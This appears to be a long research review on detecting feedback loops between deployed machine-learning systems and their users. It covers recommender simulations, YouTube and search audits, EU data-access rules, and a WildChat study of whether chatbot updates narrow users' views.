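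Khritankov ran the simulation on a well-known set of Boston house prices with two kinds of model, a simple linear one and a more flexible one. As retraining continued, the share of price variation that each model explained rose towards 100 percent. The linear model started out worse but overtook the flexible one after several rounds. An engineer choosing between them by accuracy would therefore have switched to the linear model because of the feedback loop.

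Khritankov derives a checklist from these results. A loop is possible if the model's data come from people who rely on its predictions, and if p may exceed 0.5 while s is below 1. These limits are rough, because at p = 0.75 the linear model's accuracy approached 100 percent for s up to 1.25, but the flexible model's did so only for s below 0.5. Khritankov also suggests running a simple baseline model alongside the main one, since the baseline's accuracy should not improve over time. A calmer housing market could also improve the baseline's accuracy, so this check has the same weakness as other accuracy checks.

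Errors can also grow. In simulations by Veprikov and colleagues, errors shrank towards zero when everyone followed the predictions exactly (p = 1, s = 0), grew without limit when everyone used them loosely (p = 1, s = 3), and hardly changed when few people used them (p = 0.1, s = 0.9). The formula above gives the same pattern, multiplying the squared error in one round by 0, 3 and 0.99 respectively.

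Measuring p and s in a live system would be difficult. A website can record who looked at an estimate, but not who relied on it. Sale prices close to the estimates don't reveal s either, because the estimates may simply be accurate.

A holdout would help by measuring p(1 − s). Suppose the website hides its estimates for a random share of houses, and the mean squared error is 0.040 for those houses and 0.0204 for the rest. The ratio is 0.51, so p(1 − s) is 0.49. This fits both p = 0.7 with s = 0.3, which meets the checklist's conditions, and p = 0.49 with s = 0, which does not. The product is still more useful to an operator than the checklist, because it measures how much the estimates pull prices towards themselves.

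Khritankov and Pilkevich (2021), in *Existence conditions for hidden feedback loops in online recommender systems*, use a similar approach to study changing tastes. Their simulated user becomes slightly more interested in an item after clicking on it and slightly less interested after ignoring it. They define a feedback loop as interest that keeps moving further from its starting point. Random moment-to-moment variation in the user's interest did not prevent the loop, but the loop was limited when the user occasionally lost interest and started afresh.

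The average change in interest per step is at most 0.005. If interest returns to its starting point with probability q at each step, its average rise is at most 0.005 × (1/q − 1). For a user who initially clicks on an item half the time, this limit is about 0.5 when q = 0.01, which means clicking 62 percent of the time. When q = 0.001, the limit is about 5, which means clicking more than 99 percent of the time. The severity of the loop therefore depends on how often people lose interest, which Khritankov and Pilkevich leave for others to estimate from real behaviour. In their simulations, interest also grew when items were chosen at random, though more slowly, so some of the growth comes from their assumption about how tastes change rather than from the recommender's learning.

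### Individual and collective diversity

Some studies have found that recommenders lead each person to consume a wider variety of items while the population as a whole concentrates on fewer. Researchers call this the diversity paradox, though the two findings are compatible.

Suppose a shop sells tea, bread, rice and soap. Ana buys tea eight times and bread twice, and Ben buys rice eight times and soap twice. With a recommender, each of them buys tea five times and bread five times. Each person's purchases are now even, so the individual Gini coefficient falls from 0.3 to 0, which counts as greater diversity. But nobody buys rice or soap any more, and the coefficient for total sales rises from 0.3 to 0.5.

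In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) studied the paradox using the Amazon purchases of 1,021 people, covering 1,448 items, and the listening histories of 366 users of the music site Last.fm, covering 9,254 artists. They trained eight recommenders on the first months of data, then simulated two years of choices, retraining the recommenders every month. Each simulated person made as many choices per day as the real one had.

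Each choice came from the recommender's list of 20 items with a probability called the adoption rate, which the researchers varied from 0 to 1. The other choices came from a mixture of generally popular items, personal favourites and unfamiliar items. The researchers ran every combination five times.

At the end of the two years, individual consumption was generally more even at higher adoption rates, strongly so on Last.fm and only slightly on Amazon. Collective diversity on Amazon usually fell as adoption rose. With SpectralCF, the collective Gini coefficient rose from 0.71 at zero adoption to 0.95 at full adoption. Three of the eight recommenders more than doubled the average overlap between Amazon shoppers. On Last.fm, no recommender raised it by more than about 15 percent.

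A few months earlier, largely the same group (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) had reported in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* that the loop increases individual diversity. The 2026 paper calls this increase illusory, because individual diversity fell month after month at any fixed adoption rate.

The newer interpretation is also open to question. A decline over time may have other causes, so adoption rates should be compared at the same date. The study includes an adoption rate of zero, and individual diversity fell in much the same way at every rate, so the recommender can't be the main cause of the decline. Part of the decline may come from the measure. Someone who has bought five items once each has a Gini coefficient of 0, and the coefficient rises as soon as that person buys one of them again.

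The collective results on Amazon are better evidence of an effect because the curves differed between adoption rates. When adoption was higher, concentration rose faster at first, then levelled off. This comparison still measures the recommender's whole influence, including recommendations it would have made without retraining. To isolate the effect of retraining, the researchers would also need to run a recommender that trained once and stayed fixed for the same two years.

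The individual Gini coefficient measures how evenly people spread their choices over items they already consume, not how many items they try. Barlacchi and colleagues note that SpectralCF made Last.fm users' listening more even without leading them to explore. To find out whether people were discovering new music, an operator would also need to count new artists.

### What simulations can and cannot establish

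Simulations are a good way to choose a metric before anyone relies on it. An engineer can make simulated users converge by a known amount and check whether the metric rises, without experimenting on real users. The Jaccard index fails this test when creators imitate one another.

Simulations can also test detectors, as Google's researchers did when they planted loops in historical search logs. *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* (2020) argues that success in simulation doesn't guarantee success in the real world, but that a recommender which fails in simulation will probably fail in practice too. By the same reasoning, a detector that misses a strong loop in a simple simulation will probably miss loops in deployed systems.

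A third use of simulation is to estimate how long a loop takes to become visible. An engineer can plant a loop of a given strength and count the retraining cycles until the metric moves beyond its normal variation. Lucherini and colleagues found large differences between runs in their simulation with creators, and averaged hundreds of runs to get a clear result. A live platform has only one history, so its operator should compare the expected change with the spread of single runs. Detection can then take much longer than the average curve suggests. A monitor that starts late may also detect little further change if the effect has already levelled off, as it did on Amazon.

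These estimates depend on how realistic the simulated users are. *UserArena* (2026) compared eight simulators of online shoppers with a real A/B test of two ranking policies. Each simulator applied the same two policies to 10,000 artificial users. All eight correctly predicted which policy would get more clicks, but their estimates of the difference ranged from 0.004 to 2.154 times the real one. The closest estimate was 0.713 times the real difference. Simulators based on two general-purpose GPT-6 models overestimated the difference by 58 and 115 percent.

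That test made a single comparison between two policies. In its discussion of recommenders that act as agents, *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026) warns that small errors in simulated responses can compound over many rounds of retraining. It recommends checking simulated users against real logs and live experiments, and separately checking that a long simulation remains stable. The same caution applies to simulations in which people and language models converge on shared beliefs, or in which models train repeatedly on model-written text.

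Even a simulator that reproduced a platform's records perfectly would not show that the platform has a feedback loop. For example, a simulator in which buyers follow a website's house-price estimates and one in which the estimates are accurate could generate the same sale prices.

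## Auditing a recommender from outside the company

Researchers without access to a platform's logs can still experiment on the live system. They can't split its traffic or retrain its models, but they can create accounts and record what the recommender shows each one, or ask volunteers to install software that rearranges what they see. Researchers run most of these audits to look for political bias or market power, but the results are also useful for studying feedback loops because they measure how strongly a recommender and its users influence each other.

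### Accounts that follow a script

*Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023) used 100,000 "sock puppets", automated browsers that pose as viewers. The study first estimated each video's political slant from the Twitter users who had shared it. If those users followed prominent right-wing accounts R times and left-wing ones L times, the slant is (R − L)/(R + L), which runs from −1 to +1. With R = 30 and L = 10, a video scores 0.5.

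Each sock puppet had one of five leanings, from very left to very right, and watched 100 random videos with that slant for 30 seconds each. It then recorded the recommendations on its YouTube homepage. Finally, it opened a randomly chosen political video and followed YouTube's "up next" suggestions for up to 20 steps.

The homepage reflected what the accounts had watched. The first recommendation was a very-right video for 65.5 percent of very-right accounts and a very-left video for 58 percent of very-left accounts. After 20 "up next" steps, the share of very-right videos shown to very-right accounts was 37 percent higher than at the start. Very-left accounts saw no comparable increase in very-left videos.

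The 37 percent increase is weaker evidence of a "rabbit hole" than it sounds. The share was 1.7 times its starting value after one step, which is higher than it was at the end. Each trail began with a random video, so much of the increase may come from the recommender returning to the account's usual viewing. The videos that matched an account's leaning also became barely more extreme. Their average slant moved from 0.77 to 0.79 on the far right and from −0.75 to −0.79 on the far left.

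Channels that earlier researchers had listed as extremist, conspiratorial or otherwise problematic made up 1.2 percent of recommendations at the first step and 2.5 percent at the tenth. About 36 percent of accounts encountered at least one such channel. These figures are compatible, since a 2.2 percent chance at each of 20 independent steps would expose 36 percent of accounts (1 − 0.978²⁰).

An earlier version of the audit, *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues, 2022), described the recommendations as "increasingly radical", based on shifts in average slant from 0.78 to 0.83 and from −0.80 to −0.86. It also reported that left-leaning accounts saw more left-wing videos as they followed successive recommendations. The published version found no such pattern for very-left accounts and described the shifts in slant as too small to matter much.

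The sock puppets always follow the recommendations. Haroon and colleagues therefore test how the recommender reacts to what the puppets have watched, but assume that viewers respond to the recommender. They acknowledge that they have no data on what real users click.

### Copying a real viewer, then letting the recommender choose

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, tried to separate viewers' tastes from the recommender's influence. They used desktop browsing records from 87,988 Americans, which the research company Nielsen collected between October 2021 and December 2022. From these they selected 125 viewing histories of 120 videos each. In 32 histories the news was almost entirely centrist, and in the other 93 it was mostly far-right. They deliberately oversampled far-right histories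 because these made up only about 1 percent of those available.

For each history, four bots logged in to separate accounts and watched the first 60 videos, giving YouTube the same information about all four. They then went separate ways for another 60 videos:

- The control bot watched the rest of the real person's history.
- One bot always played the first "up next" suggestion.
- One chose at random from the top 30 suggestions in the sidebar.
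- One chose at random from the top 15 on the homepage.

Identical accounts can receive different recommendations by chance, so the researchers ran most of these comparisons more than once. They defined a viewer's preference as

preference = partisanship of the control bot's videos − partisanship of the rule-following bot's videos.

A positive value means that the real person watched more partisan videos than the recommender would have chosen. The estimates were positive for all three rules. In a regression that controlled for earlier viewing history, the baseline difference was 0.029 for "up next" and 0.047 for the homepage, compared with a standard deviation of 0.08 in video scores. The difference was small for centrists and larger for people who watched a lot of far-right content, on whom the recommender had a moderating effect.

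A second experiment measured how quickly YouTube adapts when someone's viewing changes. Bots copied 30 videos of a far-right viewing history, then switched to a centrist one. Far-right recommendations had almost disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 centrist videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90. When the far-right history was 120 videos long, the homepage adapted more slowly, while the sidebar adapted at about the same rate.

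These bots reveal part of a feedback loop that needs no retraining, because what an account watches becomes an input to its next recommendations.

However, the control bot's videos reflect past recommendations as well as taste, because the real viewers had watched some of them at YouTube's suggestion. If the recommender had drawn someone towards far-right channels years earlier, the calculation would count that influence as the person's own preference. The experiment estimates only what would happen if a viewer let the recommender make every choice from now on.

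The researchers also compressed several months of viewing into two or three days. They doubt that this changed YouTube's response much, but can't rule it out.

### Why scripted accounts and real users give different answers

The two YouTube audits seem to disagree because they make different comparisons. Suppose far-right videos make up 80 percent of what a person chooses to watch, 50 percent of what YouTube recommends to that person, and 10 percent of what it recommends to a centrist. The person's recommendations are heavily one-sided compared with the centrist's but moderate compared with the person's own choices.

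Haroon and colleagues' figures fit this explanation. Their very-right accounts had watched only very-right videos, yet about a third of their first homepage recommendations were from other categories.

The procedures differed too. Haroon and colleagues used logged-out accounts that watched only political videos, each for 30 seconds. Hosseinmardi and colleagues used logged-in accounts that copied real people's viewing histories, and they varied the viewing time according to how long the person had watched. In trial runs, they found that logged-out accounts received different recommendations. They also gave every video from a channel the same political score, whereas Haroon and colleagues scored videos individually.

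Real people can ignore a recommendation, search for something else or arrive through a link on another site. Haroon and colleagues cite a study of 915 users in which 9.2 percent had watched a video from an extremist channel, but less than 1 percent of the recommendations that people followed led to such a video. A scripted account can't show how often people would accept such a recommendation. Browsing records show what people watched but not what they declined.

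Neither comparison is enough to detect a feedback loop. A recommender can moderate what the most partisan viewers watch and still make the whole population's viewing more alike, as some of the simulated recommenders did.

### Rearranging search results for volunteers

A browser extension can run a randomized experiment on real users without the platform's help. *An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) describes one called Powermeter, built for Google and Bing. It hides the results page for about 40 milliseconds while it applies a randomly chosen arrangement, such as one with two results swapped or the advertisements hidden. If someone repeats a search, the extension keeps the same arrangement. It records the position of each click but not the search terms.

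Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 volunteers made 56,971 clicks, of which the researchers analyzed 45,625. Almost all were on Google. The top result normally received 43 percent of clicks. When the extension moved it down one place, it received 24 percent, a loss of 44 percent of its clicks.

| Change to the page | Clicks lost by the top result |
|---|---|
| Moved down one place | 44% |
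| Moved down two places | About 63% |
| Shopping boxes added* | 23% |
| Ads and shopping boxes added* | 44% |
| Moved down one place, shopping boxes added* | 53% |
| Moved down one place, ads and shopping boxes added* | 66% |

*This applies only to searches on which Google normally shows a shopping box, about 3 percent of the total. The extension hid the boxes and ads, and the table reverses the result to give the effect of showing them.

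The experiment measures what *Performative Power* (2022) defines as a platform's ability to change its users' behaviour through its algorithm. For clicks on one search result, the definition is

PP = maxₐ (1/|Q|) Σ E|z₀(q) − zₐ(q)|,

where Q is a set of searches and the sum runs over each search q in it. The outcome z₀(q) is 1 if the user clicks the result under the current arrangement and 0 otherwise, and zₐ(q) is the same under an alternative arrangement a. The maximum is over all the alternatives under consideration.

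The experiment gives only a lower bound on the platform's power. Suppose moving a result loses it a click in 30 of 100 searches but gains it one in 5 others. The platform has changed the outcome of 35 searches, so its power is 0.35. Each search is shown under only one arrangement, so the experiment detects only the net change of 0.25. The extension also made only mild rearrangements, because a drastic one might spoil the search engine for its users. The European Commission had to stop an earlier experiment on Bing after a week for that reason.

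Mendler-Dünner and colleagues wanted to help competition authorities assess cases like the one in which the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service. In their example, a rival site gets 80 percent of its visitors from Google, and 70 percent of those visitors click when the site is one of the top two results. If rearranging the page removes about 53 percent of the clicks the site gets in those positions, Google can redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or roughly 30 percent, of the site's traffic.

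The same experiment shows how a search engine could treat clicks caused by its own ranking as evidence of relevance. In each arrangement, the result in first place received the most clicks on average. If a search engine learned from raw clicks, they could therefore appear to confirm whichever of these arrangements it had used. But the clicks also partly reflected quality, because Google's original top result attracted more of them in first place than the other results did when moved there. Engineers have many methods of correcting click data for position, and an outsider can't tell how well Google applies them.

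The researchers had contacted the volunteers personally or by email, so the exact percentages may not apply to everyone. The method also assumes that one search does not affect behaviour in the next. Like Bing's page-by-page experiment, it would miss a gradual loss of trust in the search engine.

### Changing a social feed for a week

During the 2024 US election campaign, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used an extension on X, formerly Twitter, to look for a change in people's feelings (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024). A language model scored political posts for eight hostile or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for political violence, and flagged those that expressed at least four.

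Participants saw an unaltered feed for three days, then spent a week in one of two parallel experiments, each with its own control group. The first experiment pushed flagged posts far down the feed, and the second added more of them. Of the 1,256 people who completed the study, 727 were in the first experiment and 529 in the second.

Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Compared with the control group, seeing fewer hostile posts raised the rating by 2.11 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and seeing more lowered it by 2.48 points (0.17 to 4.79). These effects are small and only just statistically significant, but the opposite changes produced opposite effects, which strengthens the evidence. The researchers measured the effects the day after the experiment ended, so the experiment doesn't show how long they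 last.

Earlier experiments had given mixed results. Piccardi and colleagues cite large studies on Facebook and Instagram in which switching to a chronological feed, or showing fewer posts from like-minded sources, had no detectable effect on polarization. They argue that these changes were too diffuse, since a chronological feed can contain as much hostility as a ranked one. Their experiment directly changed how much hostile content people saw. It shows that a ranking could affect people's feelings, but not that X's ranking had made its users more hostile than they would have been without it.

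Engagement data are just as important for detecting feedback loops, because platforms use engagement to rank posts. People who saw more hostile posts reshared 1.07 percent of posts, compared with 0.52 percent in their control group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The differences in likes, replies and time spent on X were not significant either. Although the experiment found a change in people, it therefore found no clear change in the engagement data X could learn from. Resharing is rare, so a larger study might still find a difference in it.

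An extension could also test whether the recommender responds to changes in users' behaviour. Piccardi and colleagues' software received X's original feed before rearranging it, so researchers could compare the original feeds sent to the treatment and control groups. These feeds would differ only by chance at first. If they diverged during the week, X would be responding to behaviour that the experiment had changed.

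The study later appeared in *Science* as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025). It presents the extension as a way to study feed ranking without depending on the platforms, which otherwise control such research.

### From changed clicks to the next model

Extension experiments measure the first link of a feedback loop, from a model's outputs to people's behaviour. Automated accounts can show that viewing history affects later recommendations to the same account. None of these audits shows whether the changed behaviour enters the data used to train the next model. A platform might discard some clicks, correct others for position or give more weight to surveys, and outsiders can't see these choices.

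Repeating an audit across model versions would provide some of the missing evidence. YouTube changed its recommender in 2019 and said that this cut viewing of borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50 to 70 percent. Hosseinmardi and colleagues can't check whether the older system drew viewers towards extremes, because nobody outside the company can run it again. Regular audits would have left a record to compare against. Haroon and colleagues have set up a website that publishes the daily recommendations shown to left-wing, moderate and right-wing automated accounts.

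Each round should use new accounts with the same viewing history, so that differences between rounds don't come from the accounts. They could still come from newly uploaded videos or from changes elsewhere in the platform's software. Limiting the comparison to videos available in both rounds would reduce the effect of new uploads.

The sample needed is modest for automated accounts. Detecting a rise from 2 to 2.5 percent in the share of a certain kind of recommendation, with an 80 percent chance of success at the usual significance level, takes about 14,000 independent recommendations per version. Recommendations to the same account are not independent, so an audit would need more, but Haroon and colleagues' accounts encountered more than five million videos in the testing phase alone.

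A repeated audit would be more informative alongside an extension experiment. If the experiment shows that featuring a certain kind of video increases clicks on it, and new accounts receive more of those videos after the next update, the results would be consistent with a loop through retraining. But engineers might have changed the ranking formula for an unrelated reason, so confirming the loop would still require training records or a data-diverted experiment inside the company.

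Outside auditors can track trends in a recommender that retrains daily, but they can't warn of problems before each new version. If the model changes only a few times a year, they could finish a round of audits between releases.

### Access to platform data in the European Union

Researchers in the European Union may be able to obtain some of the missing records. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to give vetted researchers access to data for studying "systemic risks", such as threats to elections, fundamental rights or children. The requirement applies to services that reach at least 10 percent of the EU population each month, or about 45 million people.

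The rules now apply to at least one AI assistant, ChatGPT, which the European Commission added to its list of very large search engines in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act in Search Engine*, reports on a lecture by Katrin Weller, who explained that ChatGPT counts as a search engine because it includes search functions and the Act has no separate category for AI platforms. This may leave room for dispute over data from conversations that don't involve a search.

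Researchers' access is still being worked out. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan for meeting its obligations on transparency and researchers' access, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026). X has six months, until January 2027, to carry it out. National regulators are still explaining the process to researchers. Hunsky (2026), in *AKOS*, announced that Slovenia's regulator had scheduled a briefing for December 2, 2026.

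A more basic difficulty is that neither the Act nor the more detailed rules adopted under it define "data". Annabell (2026) argues in *Regulating a floating signifier* that companies take advantage of this by interpreting the word to mean only anonymized totals and ready-made datasets. Such totals would do little to help detect a feedback loop, because an investigator needs individual records that include propensities and show whether the company later trained on each response.

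### Adapting the designs to chatbots

The experiments described above tested video recommendations, search results and social feeds, and would need some changes to work on chatbots. Scripted accounts are the easiest to adapt, since an auditor can send the same messages to each new version of a chatbot and compare the replies. This measures how the model has changed, but not how people respond to it.

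Counterfactual bots are harder to adapt to chatbots. A bot can replay someone's YouTube history whatever the site recommends, but a person's next message to a chatbot usually depends on its last reply, so replayed messages soon stop making sense if the new replies differ from the original ones. An auditor could replay only opening messages, or continue the conversation with a simulated user, which carries the risks of inaccurate simulation described earlier.

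Researchers who analyzed WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, have called for experiments using browser extensions. For example, an extension might remove flattery from a random half of replies and record whether users rate them differently. But the company would attach each rating to the reply its model wrote, not the version the user saw. If the company trained on those ratings, the audit would add errors to its training data. The extension could avoid this by choosing between two unaltered replies from the chatbot, if it could make the company's log record the one it displayed.

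## Comparing users before and after a model update: the WildChat study

Outside researchers can also look for a chatbot's feedback loop in past conversations. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, using WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They reasoned that if a model learns from its users and then influences them, each new version should make users' messages less varied. So they checked whether variety began to fall, or fell faster, when a new version replaced an old one.

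Qiu and colleagues hypothesize that a model learns people's beliefs from their writing and preferences, then repeats them to other people, who take this as independent confirmation. Those people become more confident, and the next model learns from them in turn. The researchers predict that this loop will eventually cause lock-in, in which a population converges on false beliefs that contrary evidence can hardly change. Opinions should become more alike long before that point, as users' choices did in some simulated recommenders, so the researchers treat a loss of diversity as an early sign.

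### A threshold for trust

Qiu and colleagues first describe the loop mathematically. One AI system and N − 1 people estimate the same unknown number. In each round, everyone takes a new measurement with some random error. The AI combines everyone's estimates and announces the result, and each person combines the announcement with their own measurements. Estimates with greater confidence (the reciprocal of their variance) count for more. The AI multiplies each person's stated confidence by λ₁, and each person multiplies the AI's by λ₂. A value of 0 means ignoring the other estimate, and 1 means using its stated confidence unchanged.

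People don't allow for the fact that the AI's estimate already includes their own, so they count the same evidence twice. The threshold for lock-in is

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ = 1.

At or below it, everyone still converges on the truth. Above it, the probability of converging on the truth is zero.

In the paper's example, N is 101, so there are 100 people. If both trust values are 0.1, the product is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, which is the threshold. Suppose instead that both are 0.11, and the AI becomes slightly more confident for no good reason. Each person's confidence rises by 0.11 times as much. The AI's confidence then rises by 0.11 times each person's rise, which across 100 people adds up to 1.21 times the original increase. After ten round trips, the increase is 6.7 times as large, even though nobody has learned anything new. Recycled confidence eventually outweighs new measurements, and errors from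 the early rounds become permanent. If both trust values are 0.09, the product is 0.81 and the unjustified confidence dies away.

The theorem proves that the error is permanent, but not that it is large. With trust values of 0.11 and equally accurate measurements, the typical error of the final estimate is only about 3 percent of that of a single measurement, because most early errors cancel out. Lock-in would matter more if people started with the same mistake, since the loop could then stop later evidence from correcting it.

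Qiu and colleagues caution against taking the condition literally. It would then be easier to meet as the number of users grows, but people tend to place less trust in each member of a larger group. If an assistant gave each user a weight of 1/(N − 1), the condition would become λ₂ > 1, meaning that people would have to trust the assistant's estimate more than their own. Both trust values are hard to measure in a real assistant, so the threshold explains how lock-in could happen but can't be used to warn of it.

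The researchers also simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, in place of people. The copies held opinions on questions from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for young people. In each round they consulted an "authority", another copy of the model that had read the group's opinions. On all four questions, opinions converged near one end of the scale. But the researchers described the authority to the copies as an expert and instructed them to take an unambiguous stance. The copies also received no new evidence during the simulation, and people may behave differently.

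### Measuring variety in real conversations

For the test on real users, Qiu and colleagues used 837,989 conversations from 167,062 users in WildChat. This dataset was collected over about a year, from April 2023, through a website that offered free access to GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to people who agreed to share their conversations. The researchers removed 97,809 conversations whose openings matched those of many others, because most of these probably came from automated programs.

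A language model then listed the concepts in each conversation, keeping the user's separate from the chatbot's. Software arranged about 5.4 million concepts in a tree, with specific concepts at the tips and broader clusters closer to the root. The main analysis covered "value-laden" concepts, the 2.5 percent most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

A simple count of topics would treat abortion and euthanasia as no more alike than abortion and tax policy. The researchers' own measure, lineage diversity, uses the tree to take similarity into account. It draws pairs of concepts at random and finds the smallest cluster that contains both. The formula is equivalent to

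D = 1 − log(average of |T|/|C|) / log|T|,

where |T| is the size of the whole tree and |C| is the size of that cluster. Suppose a tree has 10,000 concepts, and abortion and euthanasia both belong to a cluster of 100 concepts about medical ethics. Their ratio is 10,000/100, or 100. Abortion and tax policy have only the whole tree in common, so their ratio is 1.

| Pairs of concepts in users' messages | Average ratio | Lineage diversity |
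|---|---|---|
| All unrelated | 1 | 1 |
| Half unrelated, half within a cluster of 100 | 50.5 | 0.57 |
| All within a cluster of 100 | 100 | 0.50 |
| 99% unrelated, 1% identical | 101 | 0.50 |
| All identical | 10,000 | 0 |

The measure is very sensitive to repetition. If 1 percent of pairs are identical, diversity falls as far as it would if everyone wrote only about medical ethics. A news story that many people ask about, or a few busy users who keep returning to one subject, could therefore cause a steep fall.

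### Looking for a change of slope

Qiu and colleagues used a regression kink design. They fitted one curve to diversity before an update and another to diversity afterwards, then tested whether the slopes differed at the date of the update. For example, if diversity fell by 0.001 per week before the update and by 0.003 per week afterwards, the slope changed by −0.002. The change is also negative if diversity keeps rising but does so more slowly.

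The design relies on most other influences changing gradually. An influx of students over several months could lower diversity, but it would be unlikely to change the trend on the day of an update. The researchers used the dates on which WildChat's website switched versions. These were usually later than OpenAI's release dates, so publicity around a release is less likely to have caused the change.

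The WildChat study had enough data for three updates, two of GPT-3.5-turbo and one of GPT-4. Value-laden diversity turned downward at all three, and each change was statistically significant. For the last GPT-3.5-turbo update, however, the result depended on the measure. Four of the five alternative analyses found no significant change, and in one of those four the estimated change was upward.

The trend over the whole period was also mixed. The diversity of value-laden concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5-turbo, while the diversity of all concepts fell for both. The researchers suggest that people may have moved some specialized tasks from one model to the other, but acknowledge that this would not explain the difference in value-laden concepts.

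A fall in overall diversity could mean that different people were using the site. To check this, the researchers tested whether messages from each of the most active 1 percent of users became less varied as the number of past updates increased. They controlled for the date, the user's language, the length of conversations and other factors. All six versions of this analysis, which covered between 181 and 272 users each, estimated a fall in diversity, but only two of the estimates were statistically significant, with p-values of 0.030 and 0.035. The main measure had a p-value of 0.07, and the other three ranged from 0.35 to 0.98.

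Running six tests also makes a chance finding more likely. Under a strict correction, a p-value would have to be below 0.008 to count as significant, and none of the six is. That correction is too harsh here because the measures overlap, but the results for individual users are still weak evidence.

### Other explanations

With only three dates, the curve would turn down at all of them one time in eight by chance if upward and downward turns were equally likely. The two most recent versions both have January 25 in their names. If the website adopted them at about the same time, a single outside event could explain both changes. Running the same test at many dates without an update would show how often the curve bends for other reasons.

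A new version can also change what people ask for because it has different abilities. If it writes better code, people may bring it more programming problems, and if it refuses more political questions, they may stop asking them. Users also respond to the chatbot's replies, so a version that raises fewer topics could narrow the rest of the conversation without changing anyone's opinions. Analyzing only the opening message of each conversation would reduce this last problem.

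People may also experiment when they meet a new model. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, studied 246 WildChat users who switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Their phrasing had settled with the old model, but their first requests to the new one differed more from their recent requests. Part of this difference may reflect the passage of time. These users also chose to switch, whereas someone might not notice that a website had replaced one version of GPT-4 with another. Still, users' behaviour can change at a switch because they are curious about the new model.

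All these explanations except the outside event involve only the first link of a feedback loop, the model's influence on its users. A new version trained entirely on old books might still change what people type, and the kink test can't distinguish it from a version trained on recent conversations.

*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) illustrates the same difficulty with a simulation of 100 artificial authors. Help from a language model initially made their writing less diverse under all three mechanisms tested. Diversity fell faster and further when the simulation kept updating the shared model than under the baseline mechanism. As with the simulated recommenders, only the extra loss can be attributed to retraining.

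Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI may not have trained on WildChat conversations, which passed through its programming interface, but argue that this doesn't matter as long as the conversations resemble GPT use in general. Later evidence casts doubt on that resemblance. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, compared a larger edition of WildChat with conversations on Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Among people who used each service on ten days or fewer, creative writing made up 21.6 percent of use on WildChat and 3.5 percent on Copilot, while programming made up 14.5 and 5.1 percent. WildChat users most resembled Copilot's heaviest users.

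The researchers answer some of the other objections. Rival companies' releases did not coincide with WildChat's updates, so people leaving for a competitor are unlikely to explain the changes. The analysis of individual users looks for a lasting effect, which a brief rush to try a new version should not produce. But the researchers describe their evidence as early-stage and say they "aren't yet certain why there are such drops". The results justify running a better test but do not demonstrate a feedback loop.

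### How much prompts shift anyway

Users' prompts change a lot over a year. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) divided WildChat's English prompts into 12 periods and compared earlier prompts with later ones. They used MAUVE, a score that is close to 1 for similar collections of text and close to 0 for very different ones. The average was 0.54, compared with 0.96 for random samples from the whole dataset, and scores fell as the gap between periods grew. In a small sample the researchers read, later prompts tended to be longer and include more detailed instructions.

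They call this shift natural, but OpenAI's models also changed during the year, so the scores reflect both outside causes and any drift the models caused. Prompts from different regions were even less alike, with an average score of 0.05, so a change in where the site's users lived could affect a measure of diversity even if no one changed their habits.

The shift also gives developers a reason to retrain on recent conversations. Seegmiller and Preum trained models on prompts and replies from earlier periods and compared them with models whose training data ran up to the test period. The models trained on older data gave the worse answer in 44 percent of comparisons and the better answer in 37 percent. A developer who therefore adds new conversations to the training data may supply the second link of a feedback loop.

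Hicke and Tomlinson found that new users can account for most of a change in a population's behavior over time. They followed 11,905 Copilot users between April and September 2024. Individual users' sentences became 6 to 10 percent longer, and their other habits changed little. Changes across the whole population were about three times as large, mainly because people who joined later behaved differently from the start. This supports Qiu and colleagues' decision to check individual users, although the people they checked were unusually active.

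Even for individuals, the direction of change depends on the service. The range of tasks and subjects that Copilot users brought to the chatbot narrowed by roughly 10 to 30 percent over time. On WildChat, it widened for all but the most active users, whose range did not change significantly. The researchers identified WildChat users by their IP addresses, which is unreliable because several people can share an address and one person can have several.

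### Narrower habits without greater similarity

A person can become more repetitive without becoming more like other people. Zhu and colleagues examined how 7,955 WildChat users phrased their opening requests, after removing the details of each task. Frequent users settled on an average of two to four ways of phrasing a request within about five conversations, although they kept bringing new kinds of tasks.

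Users did not converge on the same phrasing. On a scale where 0 means identical, the average distance between different users' phrasing stayed at around 0.156 as they gained experience, while the distance between one person's successive requests was 0.08 to 0.11. These conversations come from nearly the same period as Qiu and colleagues' data. The two results are compatible, because people could raise increasingly similar moral and political subjects while each keeping their own way of asking. But if the model were making users' wording more alike, the distance between users should have shrunk.

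Changes within a conversation don't follow a single direction either. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) measures how closely people and models match each other's wording from turn to turn. Ten of 32 comparisons had a significant trend, compared with about two expected by chance. Some pairs matched more closely as the conversation went on, and others less.

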